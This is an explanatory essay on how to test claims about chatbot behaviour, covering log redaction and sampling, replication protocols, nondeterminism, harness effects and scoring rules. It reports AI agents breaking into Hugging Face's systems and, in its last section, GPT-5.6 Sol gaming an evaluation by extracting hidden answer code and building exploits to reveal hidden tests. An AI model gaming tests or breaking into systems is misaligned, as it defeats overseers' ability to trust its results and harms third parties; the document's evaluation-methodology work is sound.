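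Gemini's test was better because it included a fresh chat. Gemini was instructed to maximise the user's distress in both the long conversation and the fresh chat, and it refused in both. The first refusal cited "Protective Coherence" and the second cited "Non-Maleficence", a difference that Gemini presented as proof of a lasting change. But "Protective Coherence" came from earlier in the long conversation, where a prompt had made Gemini define a value of its own, and the post does not describe giving the fresh chat that prompt. The behaviour was the same in both chats, and the difference in vocabulary could have come from their different contexts.

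Professional investigators have had a related problem. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to read long transcripts of other AI agents and found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing without questioning it. They could spot-check its summaries against the transcripts, which readers of the two posts cannot do. A chatbot is more useful as a scorer when it is given unlabelled replies from both conditions and isn't told what the claimant hopes to find.

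### A model's account of its own design

The second post also claims that OpenAI suppressed the new abilities through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of replies to adjust a model. The author's main evidence is a chatbot's statements to that effect. When he confronted the chatbot, it described more than 100 hidden triggers and a seven-stage sequence for taking control of a conversation, which he treated as a disclosure of OpenAI's design.

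A chat model cannot normally consult its developer's design documents or the records of its own training. Its statements about itself come from its training, which includes many people's theories about chatbots, and from its context, which here included a frustrated user's accusations. The introspection experiments described earlier found that models could sometimes detect an altered activation, a much more limited ability than reporting a company's internal plans would require.

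In an early example from Lemoine's interview, LaMDA's output included the claim that inspecting its code would reveal variables that kept track of its emotions. Lemoine replied that the program was largely a neural network with billions of weights, and that nobody knew how to find feelings in it. That claim described a more conventional kind of program than LaMDA.

Researchers can check a model's self-description when they know how they trained it. Anthropic has published the log of a 781-turn audit in which Claude investigated a model with deliberately introduced flaws. Claude could question the model and search its training data. According to Claude's summary, the model described some of its biases incorrectly, for instance by claiming a preference for the colour red that it did not show. An AI wrote that summary, so it deserves some caution too, but readers can check it against the prompts,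 settings and replies in the log.

A model's explanation can still suggest useful hypotheses. If a chatbot writes that certain topics make it hedge, someone can raise those topics and comparable ones in new chats and count the hedges. The counts would be the evidence, and they might well support the explanation.

### The case for taking such reports seriously

Long private conversations reach conditions that ordinary tests miss. An evaluator who sends a model 500 separate questions will not discover what happens after 500 turns about a single lawsuit, with years of documents and a user who badly needs to win. Someone who is not running an experiment will be the first to notice a behaviour that appears only under those conditions. The second post recommends long-term studies of persistent interactions, which is reasonable whether or not its author is right about his own case.

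A single instance can also be decisive. If a company claims that its chatbot never reveals one customer's data to another, one authentic log in which it does so refutes the claim, even if the person presenting it left out thousands of harmless replies. That person still has to show that the log is authentic and that the output means what they take it to mean.

The same logic can count against a claimant. In the first post, the author wrote that no standard AI produces a response like the one about his settlement. This is also a "never" claim, so one fresh chat that produced such a response from the same pasted history would refute it.

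Privacy is a good reason to withhold a log. Conversations about a family dispute contain facts about relatives, opponents and witnesses who never agreed to publication. Removing their names may not protect them, because dates and events together can identify a person. A litigant who reveals his strategy may also harm his own case. Companies withhold material for security or commercial secrecy. Withholding evidence for a good reason is excusable, but readers still do not have that evidence.

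The first of the two posts acknowledges several of these difficulties: there was no control group, the chatbot may have invented its explanations, and the original conversation no longer works properly. The post also invites others to attempt a replication.

### Redacted logs and random samples

The most direct solution is for the claimant to publish every turn of the log in order, replacing private details with labels such as "name of judge". If a whole turn is private, the claimant leaves a blank in its place and gives its date and length. Readers can then count the replies, see the failures and check what came before each excerpt.

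The claimant can also hash each original turn separately and publish the hashes with the redacted log. The claimant needs to add a long random string to each turn before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short message and test the guess against the hash. If someone later disputes a turn, the claimant can show an inspector that turn and its random string to prove that it matches the published hash, without revealing the other turns.

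Redacting two million words is a lot of work, since just reading them at 250 words a minute takes about 133 hours. A random sample drawn by an outsider takes much less work. The claimant numbers all the replies and publishes a hash of the numbered file, so that any later deletion can be detected. The outsider then draws, say, 200 numbers at random, and the claimant releases those replies and their prompts with private details removed. At 400 words each, they take a little over five hours to read.

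If 20 of the 200 replies show the claimed behaviour, the rate in the whole conversation is probably between 7% and 15%. If none of them does, the rate is probably below about 1.5%. That result can show that the behaviour is not typical, but not that it never happened. If only five of the 5,000 replies show the behaviour, a sample of 200 has less than a one-in-five chance of including any of them.

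### Open files and the MIT exam preprint

Academics also make claims that fail when other people see the files. The preprint *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (2023) used 4,550 questions and solutions from the courses in MIT's degrees in mathematics and in electrical engineering and computer science. It reported that GPT-4, with the right prompting, scored 100% on a test set that excluded image-based questions.

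Three MIT undergraduates, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, examined the released files. They found, in *What follows is a critical analysis*, that nobody could have answered some of the test questions from the incomplete text supplied, which made a perfect score suspicious.

The grading code had a larger problem. GPT-4 compared each answer with the official solution, and if the answer was wrong, the software tried again with a different prompt, stopping as soon as an answer passed. Students taking an exam don't get retries based on the answer key. If a model has a 40% chance of getting a question right on each try, and the tries are independent, it has a 95% chance of getting it right at least once in six tries (1 − 0.6^6). Choosing impressive excerpts from a long chat is the same kind of selection, done by a person instead of software.

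The preprint appeared in June 2023, and the students published their criticism the same month. They did not need the researchers' cooperation, or to judge whether the researchers were honest. If the preprint had contained only a description of the method and a few well-answered questions, its readers would have been in much the same position as readers of the two posts.

### Inspection behind closed doors

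When a log cannot be public, an outsider can inspect it in confidence. OpenAI agreed to such an inspection in late July 2026, after its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt came from Redwood Research on a contract with METR.

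OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a separate store. They spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the material.

The investigators first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, the company gave them a broader one. To test its coverage, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript each had come from. They estimated from this that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. Readers who see only selected exhibits cannot make such an estimate.

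During the inspection, Wijk and colleagues could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so they could not query it to reproduce its behaviour. OpenAI set the range of dates, and the agreement confined them to seven questions and excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and the extent of the security breach. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction, but most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity. The investigators could not rule out that someone or something had altered the records before handover.

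OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stood by their findings. In a comment on the report, one reader called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and suggested that the law should compel companies to submit to investigation after sufficiently severe incidents.

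Someone with a private log could offer a similar arrangement on a small scale. An inspector under a confidentiality agreement could read whatever parts of the conversation they chose, then publish how many replies they had read, what failures they had found and what the claimant had refused to show. The inspector's freedom to choose what to read matters most, and the offer of sanitised excerpts in the long-conversation case does not include it.

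### Tests that need no private log

Readers can test some claims without seeing the original conversation. The two posts include a test meant to show that the chatbot's skill in strategy had spread beyond law. Their author asked it how a young radio astronomer should report a supervisor who may have fabricated data. He printed the whole prompt, which contains nothing private. The chatbot responded with a six-phase plan that cited federal regulations. He contrasted this with the generic advice that "standard AI" gives, but printed no examples of that advice.

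A stranger could give the same prompt to 20 new chats and ask an expert to rate the new answers and the original without knowing which was which. If the new answers were rated as highly, the original would no longer be evidence that the long conversation had added anything. If they were rated lower, the next step would be to repeat the test with a long invented case history pasted in first. The result would bear on the original claim only if the new chats used the same model, and the name "ChatGPT-4" is too vague to identify it.

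## Recording which model was tested and through what access

A replication protocol is a set of instructions complete enough for a stranger to run a test again and score it the same way. It has to describe the tested system in some detail, because the stranger must first set up the same one. The table lists the fields this description needs. The reasoning budget is the amount of working a model may do before it answers, and the harness is the software that sends prompts to a model, manages its context and tools, and records its replies.

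| Field | What can go wrong without it | Can an app user find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Two companies can run the same model behind different software | Yes, unless a third-party app hides it |
| Snapshot or alias | A later tester may get another model under the same name | Usually only the product name in the menu |
| Identifier returned with each reply | Nobody can tell whether the service switched models partway through | No, only through an API |
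| Dates and times | Readers cannot match replies to product updates | Yes |
| App or API | A tester may leave out the instructions and memory that the app adds | Yes |
| Account tier | A free account may reach a different model | Yes |
| Region | Features such as memory may differ | Yes |
| System prompt | A behaviour the company asked for can look spontaneous | Partly, since some companies publish some prompts |
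| Memory and custom instructions | An old note can look like a new ability | Mostly, though the app may not list everything it used |
| Tools | A web search can look like the model's own skill | Mostly, from the settings and the sources in a reply |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature and seed | Testers cannot match how much the replies vary | No |
| Reasoning budget | Longer working can look like a new skill | Partly: a menu may offer "Instant" or "Thinking" but no figure |
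| Token limit | A cut-off or empty reply can look like an inability | No |
| Harness version | A change in the software can look like a change in the model | No, though API testers can record their own |

Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, treat the model's name and version, the settings the researcher chose and the test date as the minimum to report. They also recommend recording any settings left at their defaults, because the provider can change them later. Where a commercial product hides some of this information, they ask researchers to report what they can see and acknowledge what is missing.

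An app user can meet that standard in a few minutes. The woman with the crosswords could write that she used the ChatGPT website on a paid plan in Britain between two and three o'clock on 7 October 2026. She would copy the model's name from the menu, attach her saved memories and custom instructions, and note that web search was off. She would add that she couldn't see the snapshot, the system prompt, the token limit or the sampling settings. A stranger repeating her test would then know which differences from her setup they couldn't rule out.

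Account tier affects access to older models as well as new ones. In May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, only paying users could reach o3 and GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT, and they had to turn these models on in the settings.

### An alias that changed during a study

Bae, Kil and colleagues (2026), in *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard*, studied machine translation of the *Seungjeongwon Ilgi*, the daily journal of Korea's royal secretariat from 1623 to 1910. They used one of their models through a commercial API under the alias gemma-4-26b-a4b-it. In the original run, the model completed all 300 test documents with a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply. When they later reran the same code with the same parameters and prompts, the mean output fell from 244 characters to 34, and 185 of the 300 outputs were empty.

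The model wrote out its reasoning before each translation, and the reasoning counted towards the token limit. On many documents, it reached the limit before starting the translation. The researchers tried three settings that might have turned the reasoning off, but the API rejected all of them. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens solved most of the problem, but the model still did not finish 34 documents. The team left this model out when they repeated part of the study on a second sample of documents.

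Anyone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the model had lost the ability to translate. Bae and colleagues could diagnose the fault because they had the raw outputs and knew the token limit. The alias looks like the name of one fixed model, and the weights behind it may never have changed, because a new default reasoning setting could have caused the same fault. The same could happen with OpenAI's API, which also counts hidden reasoning towards the limit on a reply.

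Researchers have worried about such changes since 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reported large changes on several tasks, including a fall in the share of GPT-4's code that ran as written. Critics replied that the June version often put formatting marks around its code, and the test treated those marks as part of the program, so correct code could fail. The change in GPT-4's behaviour could break a customer's software, but this result didn't show that the model had become worse at programming. Vaccaro cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou's work as a reason to record the API version and the date of access.

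Researchers can check for changes to the service with little effort by sending the same 20 prompts, unrelated to the test, at the start and end of every session and saving the replies. If the model's crossword score drops in the same week that its replies to those prompts become much shorter, the service has probably changed. If only the crossword score drops, the cause is more likely to be the chat or the clues.

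### Why temperature 0 does not fix the reply

Identical requests can produce different replies even when nobody has changed the model. Testers often try to prevent this by setting the temperature to 0. The formula given earlier would then divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and always picks the token with the highest score. In principle, the same prompt should then always produce the same reply.

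A model on a shared server often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature zero, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why. Computers round the numbers they work with, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

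Running a language model involves many such additions. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so a request sent at a busy time can produce slightly different scores from the same request sent at a quiet time. The reply is usually the same, but when two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, the difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

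Thinking Machines Lab disputes the common explanation that replies vary because chips do many calculations at once and may finish them in an unpredictable order. When its researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip with the same data, the results were identical every time.

The company then asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the company used software that kept the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

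That software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short replies in a separate test with a smaller model. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that model-serving programs have begun to adopt this approach, so the problem may shrink. Someone who runs a model on their own machine can choose it now, but customers of a commercial API usually cannot control how the company batches their requests.

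Many of the differences are harmless, such as "Queens, New York" versus "New York City". In a crossword test, the explanation can vary as long as the answer stays the same. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites work in which the final answers also varied at temperature 0, so a tester can't assume that only the wording will change.

A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of pseudo-random draws, so two runs at an ordinary temperature with the same seed make the same draws. It cannot prevent rounding differences. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that it also has no effect on anything outside the sampling, so a web page the model reads or the material the product retrieves from memory may change between two runs.

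Setting the temperature to 0 and fixing the seed does not guarantee identical replies. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), a guide that the company has since archived, shows five replies from GPT-3.5 to the same request for a short news item about Mars, all generated with these settings. The five replies contained four different texts, although they were much more alike than five replies generated without the settings. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* adds that replies generally become less repeatable as the token limit rises, which makes sense because a longer reply has more places where two tokens can be almost equally likely.

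Baltes and colleagues recommend treating temperature 0 as one of several measures, along with a fixed seed and an archive of the raw outputs. Setting the temperature to 0 can make replies more repetitive or otherwise worse, so a test at that setting may misrepresent a product that runs at a higher one. Testers still need repeated trials, which should be spread over different times of day.

### What a system fingerprint tells a tester

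Some APIs return a system fingerprint with each reply. OpenAI's 2023 guide describes it as an identifier for the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and other configuration. If the fingerprint changes during an experiment, the system behind the API may have changed, and the tester should compare the replies from before and after.

Testers cannot tell from the fingerprint what changed. According to the same guide, it also changes when the tester alters the request settings, so a new fingerprint may not mean that the company changed anything. Sometimes it varies for no visible reason. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, an older post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user sent four requests to one GPT-3.5 snapshot and received two different fingerprints.

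An unchanged fingerprint does not prove identical behaviour either, since all five Mars replies had the same one. Baltes and colleagues note that users cannot ask the API to return to an earlier fingerprint. A replicator therefore cannot use it to recover the original system, but it is worth saving because doing so takes no extra effort and it may explain an odd result later.

### One model with two scores

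The harness can matter more than any of these settings. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The first came from its Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second came from the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

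The headline scores also used different reasoning budgets, "max" for the first and "high" for the second. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for every level, so readers can compare the harnesses fairly.

| Reasoning budget | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
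| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Provider Adapter scores at least 35 points higher than the Standard harness at every reasoning level. The reasoning budget makes a large difference in the Standard harness and very little in the Provider Adapter, so a report that gave only the harness or only the budget would be hard to interpret. Standard scores also don't rise steadily with the budget. They are higher at "none" than at "low", so a tester who tried only those two levels might conclude that reasoning makes the model worse.

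Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with features its provider built. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, still a very large gap.

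OpenAI had found a similar effect with Sol two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company changed how the harness handled the model's history. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI benefits from the higher figure, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra found an effect in the same direction.

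OpenAI uses both settings, retained reasoning and condensed history, in ChatGPT, so in a long conversation the woman's early clues may reach the model only as a summary that she cannot see. A stranger who pasted her entire transcript into an API would give the model more of her history than the app does, and one whose harness dropped the oldest messages might give it less. Either test could produce a different score from hers without showing that her report was wrong. The protocol should state what the harness does when a conversation no longer fits in the context.

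### When the provider withdraws the model

A record of which model was tested is of limited use once nobody can run that model. OpenAI puts each model in its API into one of three states. An active model is available to customers and has no announced retirement. A deprecated model still works but has a shutdown date. A model that has been shut down no longer accepts requests through the standard API. OpenAI promises to notify affected customers by email and in its documentation.

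ChatGPT and the API retire models on different timetables. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but stayed in the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In May, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 days' for GPT-4.5. The API version is the natural substitute for a model that has left the app, but it is not an exact one. The API alias for ChatGPT's own version of GPT-4o, chatgpt-4o-latest, also closed in February.

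Anyone planning a replication should check the model's shutdown date first. The GPT-5 snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07, for example, is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, according to the list posted in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. After that date, researchers can still reproduce an analysis from saved outputs, but they can't collect new outputs from the same model to replicate the result.

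When a company shuts down a model, outside testers lose access to it, but the company may keep the weights. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Those models could be tested later, but only if Anthropic agrees to run them or let others use them. If a model's weights are public, testers can keep their own copy and publish its hash to identify the exact file. Baltes and colleagues recommend including such a model in a study as a baseline. Others can rerun it years later, although its results do not establish how a different commercial model behaved.

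### A persona that disappeared

Timothy Camerlinck submitted an account of a lost chatbot persona to LessWrong, which rejected it automatically under its rule against text written with a language model. In October 2024, he began talking to "ChatGPT-4" almost daily and gave it explicit permission to form opinions, disagree and keep a consistent voice. Over five weeks, he says, it developed a stable persona, which he called Nyx. He does not claim that it was conscious. He sent OpenAI a report about it on 24 November. In early December, he writes, "system constraints tightened", and the persona collapsed within days. His attempts to restore it failed.

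A sudden ending is quite plausible, since Bae and colleagues saw a model's output collapse without changing anything themselves. But Camerlinck identifies no snapshot or announced update, and his post includes no logs. "ChatGPT-4" could mean GPT-4 or GPT-4o, both of which ChatGPT offered at the time. OpenAI may have changed the model or its instructions. The stored memory may also have changed, or the early messages that set up the persona may no longer have fitted in the context.

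Part of the account can still be tested. After the chatbot's memory was accidentally erased, Camerlinck partly rebuilt the persona from text he had saved elsewhere. He then asked it to describe a physical form for itself, and the description closely matched one from before the erasure. He concludes that the persona did not depend only on stored memory. However, the saved text could have steered the answer even if it did not contain the earlier description. Someone could give that text to 20 new chats, leave it out of 20 others, and ask all 40 for a description. A judge who didn't know which chats had received the text would then compare each description with the original.

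If the chats with the text came much closer, the text would be enough to bring back at least that part of Nyx, even in a newer model. If all 40 came equally close, the match after the wipe would be unremarkable, because the model tends to describe such a character that way for anyone. If none came close, the result would show very little, because the model of late 2024 might have responded differently. A GPT-4o snapshot from that period would be a better test while OpenAI still offers one, though it would lack the instructions and memory that ChatGPT gave the model then.

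No new experiment can establish why the persona collapsed in December 2024, because nobody outside OpenAI can recreate the product as it was in the weeks before and after. Complete logs would help, because they might show which model name the app displayed, when the replies changed, and whether Camerlinck had also started writing different prompts. Logs from other users in the same fortnight would help more, since a change to the product would probably have affected their chats too.

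## Prompts, comparison conditions, repeated trials and scoring

Besides the system setup, a replication protocol must specify what to type, what to compare, how often to repeat the test and how to score the replies. The crossword claim, that after six months the woman's chat solves cryptic clues a fresh chat gets wrong, is specific enough to make a good worked example. The protocol below tests it on a fixed snapshot through the API, with web search off. The same design would suit the 743-day legal conversation, with legal problems instead of clues.

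### The clues, the prompt and the history file

Published clues make poor test items because they may be in the model's training data along with their answers. So the woman asks a clue-setter for five unpublished puzzles of 30 clues each and keeps them off the internet until the test is over. She also searches her old conversation and replaces any test clue that appears there.

Every conversation in the test ends with the same message, except for the clue: "Solve this cryptic crossword clue. Write one answer in capital letters on the first line. Below it, explain how the wordplay gives that answer. Clue: Listen, confused and quiet (6)." The answer is SILENT. The word "confused" signals an anagram of "listen", "quiet" is the definition, and the number gives the length of the answer.

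The protocol has to print this message in full. Vaccaro asks for prompts to be reported word for word, because small changes in wording or formatting can alter a model's behaviour. Baltes and colleagues cite research in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Most changes will matter much less, but the woman is looking for a difference of about 20 points, and a careless rewording could create or hide a difference of that size.

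A tester's message should not reveal what she hopes to find. If she writes "You've become so good at these!" in her old chat and types only the clue in a new one, the encouragement could explain any difference. Using software to send identical text every time avoids this and prevents her from hinting at an answer through her phrasing.

Her old conversation goes into a file, with every message in order and labelled as hers or the model's. The software can send these messages through the API as earlier turns, followed by the test message. Pasting the whole conversation into a single message would be a different test, because the model would receive it as a document. The file should also include any stored memories and custom instructions that she can see in the app.

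### Four conditions

The software gives each clue to the model in four separate conversations, which differ only in what comes before the test message:

- Full history: the complete file of the woman's conversation.
- Factual summary: a page of notes drawn from that conversation, such as which newspapers she reads, which abbreviations have come up and how she likes an answer laid out. Someone who has not seen the test clues writes the notes and leaves out all worked clues.
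- Unrelated history: a conversation of the same length and a similar tone about something else, such as another user's six months of gardening questions.
- Fresh chat alone: nothing.

| Full history compared with | Rival explanation that a clear win makes unlikely |
|---|---|
| Fresh chat alone | The model solves these clues equally well in any chat, and the woman remembered the successes |
| Unrelated history | Any long, friendly conversation improves the answers |
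| Factual summary | A page of notes, which stored memory could also supply, is enough |

The software runs the 600 conversations in random order over several days, so if the company updates its service partway through, the change affects all four conditions about equally.

Even if the model solves crosswords better with the woman's history than with the unrelated one, her history may not have helped. Thousands of messages about gardening might instead have made the model worse. Comparing results from the unrelated history and the fresh chat can reveal this.

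If the summary works as well as the full history, and both work better than the fresh chat, the result is still useful to the woman, because she can get the whole benefit by pasting one page into any chat. But the six months would have helped only by providing material for the summary.

Even three clear wins would not rule out the ordinary explanation that the worked clues in the full history help simply as examples. A follow-up could add a fifth condition with the same number of worked clues from a published book. If those clues helped just as much, the benefit would come from having examples, and any reader of the book could reproduce it.

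### How many conversations the test needs

Suppose the model really solves 50% of the clues with the full history and 30% in a fresh chat. The number of conversations needed in each condition depends on how large a risk of missing that difference the woman will accept. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. If the two rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *a* is their average, the number per condition is

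*n* = [1.96 √(2*a*(1 − *a*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% significance level, where "two-sided" means the test would also detect harm from the history, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the formula gives about 93 conversations per condition, and smaller differences need far more.

| True success rates | Conversations per condition |
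|---|---|
| 50% and 10% | 20 |
| 50% and 20% | 39 |
| 50% and 30% | 93 |
| 50% and 40% | 388 |

With only 20 conversations per condition, a test would miss a real difference between 50% and 30% about three times in four.

The woman uses 150 clues instead of 93 because her claim requires the full history to do better in all three comparisons. With 93 clues, each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference, so the chance that all three succeed is lower. With 150, each has about a 94% chance, and the chance that all three succeed is at least 80%. She does not need a stricter significance level for running three tests, because a chance result in one comparison would not be enough to support her claim.

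All four conditions use the same clues, which allows a clue-by-clue comparison. Baltes and colleagues list McNemar's test as suitable for yes-or-no results. It tests whether the clues that the model solves in one condition but not the other split evenly between the two conditions. If the model solves 40 clues only with the full history and 15 only in the fresh chat, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.1% of the time.

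### Why ten replies can count as two

The woman could save effort by asking ten clues in each conversation, but earlier answers influence later ones, so the ten scores would not be independent. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of scored replies per conversation, and *r* is the correlation between scores from the same conversation. An *r* of 0 means the replies are unrelated, and an *r* of 1 means they always succeed or fail together. With ten replies and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the ten replies carry as much information as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones.

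At that correlation, even 1,000 replies from the same conversation would count as slightly less than two independent replies. The protocol therefore starts a new conversation for every clue and treats the conversation as the unit of analysis, so each one counts as a single observation.

The 150 full-history conversations all start from the same file, so they can show only the effect of that history. Supporting the claim that long conversations in general improve a chatbot requires histories from many users, and the woman's file and the 743-day conversation are each a sample of one.

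### When a behaviour never appears

Claims about new abilities often include the word "never", as in "a fresh chat never gets these right". If a behaviour has a true rate of *p*, the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. By this "rule of three", a behaviour that doesn't occur in *n* trials could still plausibly have a true rate as high as 3/*n*.

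If the fresh chat solved none of the 150 clues, its true success rate could therefore be as high as 2%. To show that a behaviour occurs less than once in 1,000 conversations, a tester would need about 3,000 conversations without it. The approximation is a little high for small samples: for ten trials it gives a limit of 30%, but the exact limit is 26%.

Lederman and Mahowald found no false alarms in 30 Qwen trials, which by the same rule is compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 10%. The rule assumes that trials are independent. If 100 replies came from ten chats, with a correlation of 0.5 between replies within each chat, the upper limit would be about 15% instead of 3%.

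### A rubric with borderline cases

Software can check whether the first line of a reply matches the setter's solution, and that is the main outcome of the test. But the woman also claims that her chatbot explains the wordplay better, and judging an explanation requires a person. A rubric is the written set of rules that scorers follow. Its most useful part is a set of examples that fall close to the line:

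| Reply to "Listen, confused and quiet (6)" | Answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| SILENT, an anagram of "listen" meaning "quiet" | Right | Pass |
| SILENT, because a confused listener stops talking | Right | Fail |
| ENLIST, an anagram of "listen" | Wrong | Fail, because nothing in the clue defines it |
| "SILENT or ENLIST" | Wrong, because the prompt asks for one answer | Not scored |
| "Silent", in lower case, with the correct anagram | Right | Pass |

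Without the fourth example, one scorer might accept a hedged answer and another reject it. If long chats produce more hedging, that disagreement could change the result.

Baltes and colleagues describe how to develop such rules. Two or three experts judge a first batch of replies together and write down their reasons. They then score further batches separately, measure their agreement, discuss the disagreements and revise the rules. Once agreement has stayed high for two or three batches, one person can score the rest. The woman should develop her rules on practice clues, so that nobody adjusts them after reading the test replies.

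The percentage of replies on which two scorers agree can be misleading, because they will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

*α* = 1 − *D*_o / *D*_e

where *D*_o is the observed rate of disagreement and *D*_e is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two scorers agree on 90 of 100 explanations. If they pass about half of the explanations, alpha is about 0.80. If they pass about 90%, they would agree on most explanations by chance, and alpha is only about 0.45. Baltes and colleagues cite Krippendorff's own thresholds, which treat 0.8 and above as reliable, 0.667 to 0.8 as good enough for tentative conclusions, and anything lower as unusable.

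Scorers should not know which condition produced a reply. Someone who expects the long chat to be insightful will find more insight in its answers. Even with the file names hidden, a full-history reply may reveal its condition by addressing the woman by name or mentioning a clue from last month, so a helper who does no scoring removes such details. Afterwards, the scorers guess the condition of each reply. With four equally common conditions, random guesses would be right about 25% of the time, so a much higher figure means the scorers could tell the conditions apart.

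Blinding does not remove every bias. Baltes and colleagues cite work in which paid annotators marked fewer errors in confidently phrased text. Scoring with separate pass-or-fail questions, such as whether the explanation accounts for every word of the clue, reduces this bias.

### Refusals, retries and unreadable replies

Some replies will contain no usable answer, because the model may refuse, run out of tokens or fail to follow the requested format. Vaccaro asks researchers to decide in advance how to treat these replies, because they could otherwise wait to see which treatment helps their claim.

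Suppose the full history produces 45 right answers, 40 wrong ones and 15 replies that stop before giving an answer, while the fresh chat produces 45 right and 55 wrong. If unfinished replies count as failures, both conditions score 45%. If the tester excludes them, the full history scores 45 out of 85, or 53%. Retrying them until the model answers would probably have a similar effect. All three rules are defensible, but the choice between them can affect whether the full history appears to have an advantage.

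The crossword protocol allows a request to be retried only when the API returns an error and no text, and at most three times. All other replies count. The main analysis treats refusals and unfinished replies as failures, and the report also gives their number for each condition. If the software cannot find an answer on the first line, a blind scorer reads the reply and decides whether it contains exactly one answer.

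The number of attempts allowed per clue also needs a rule, and the crossword test allows one. Software researchers use pass@*k* for the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* for the chance that all of them do. A model that solves a clue 60% of the time has a pass@3 of 94% and a pass^3 of 22%, so a claimant who reports that it solved the clue in three tries and a critic who replies that it couldn't do so reliably may be describing the same model.

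### One evaluation with three results

A scoring rule can greatly change a result. METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and its headline estimate depended mainly on how to count cheating. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against reading this as how long the model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

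METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

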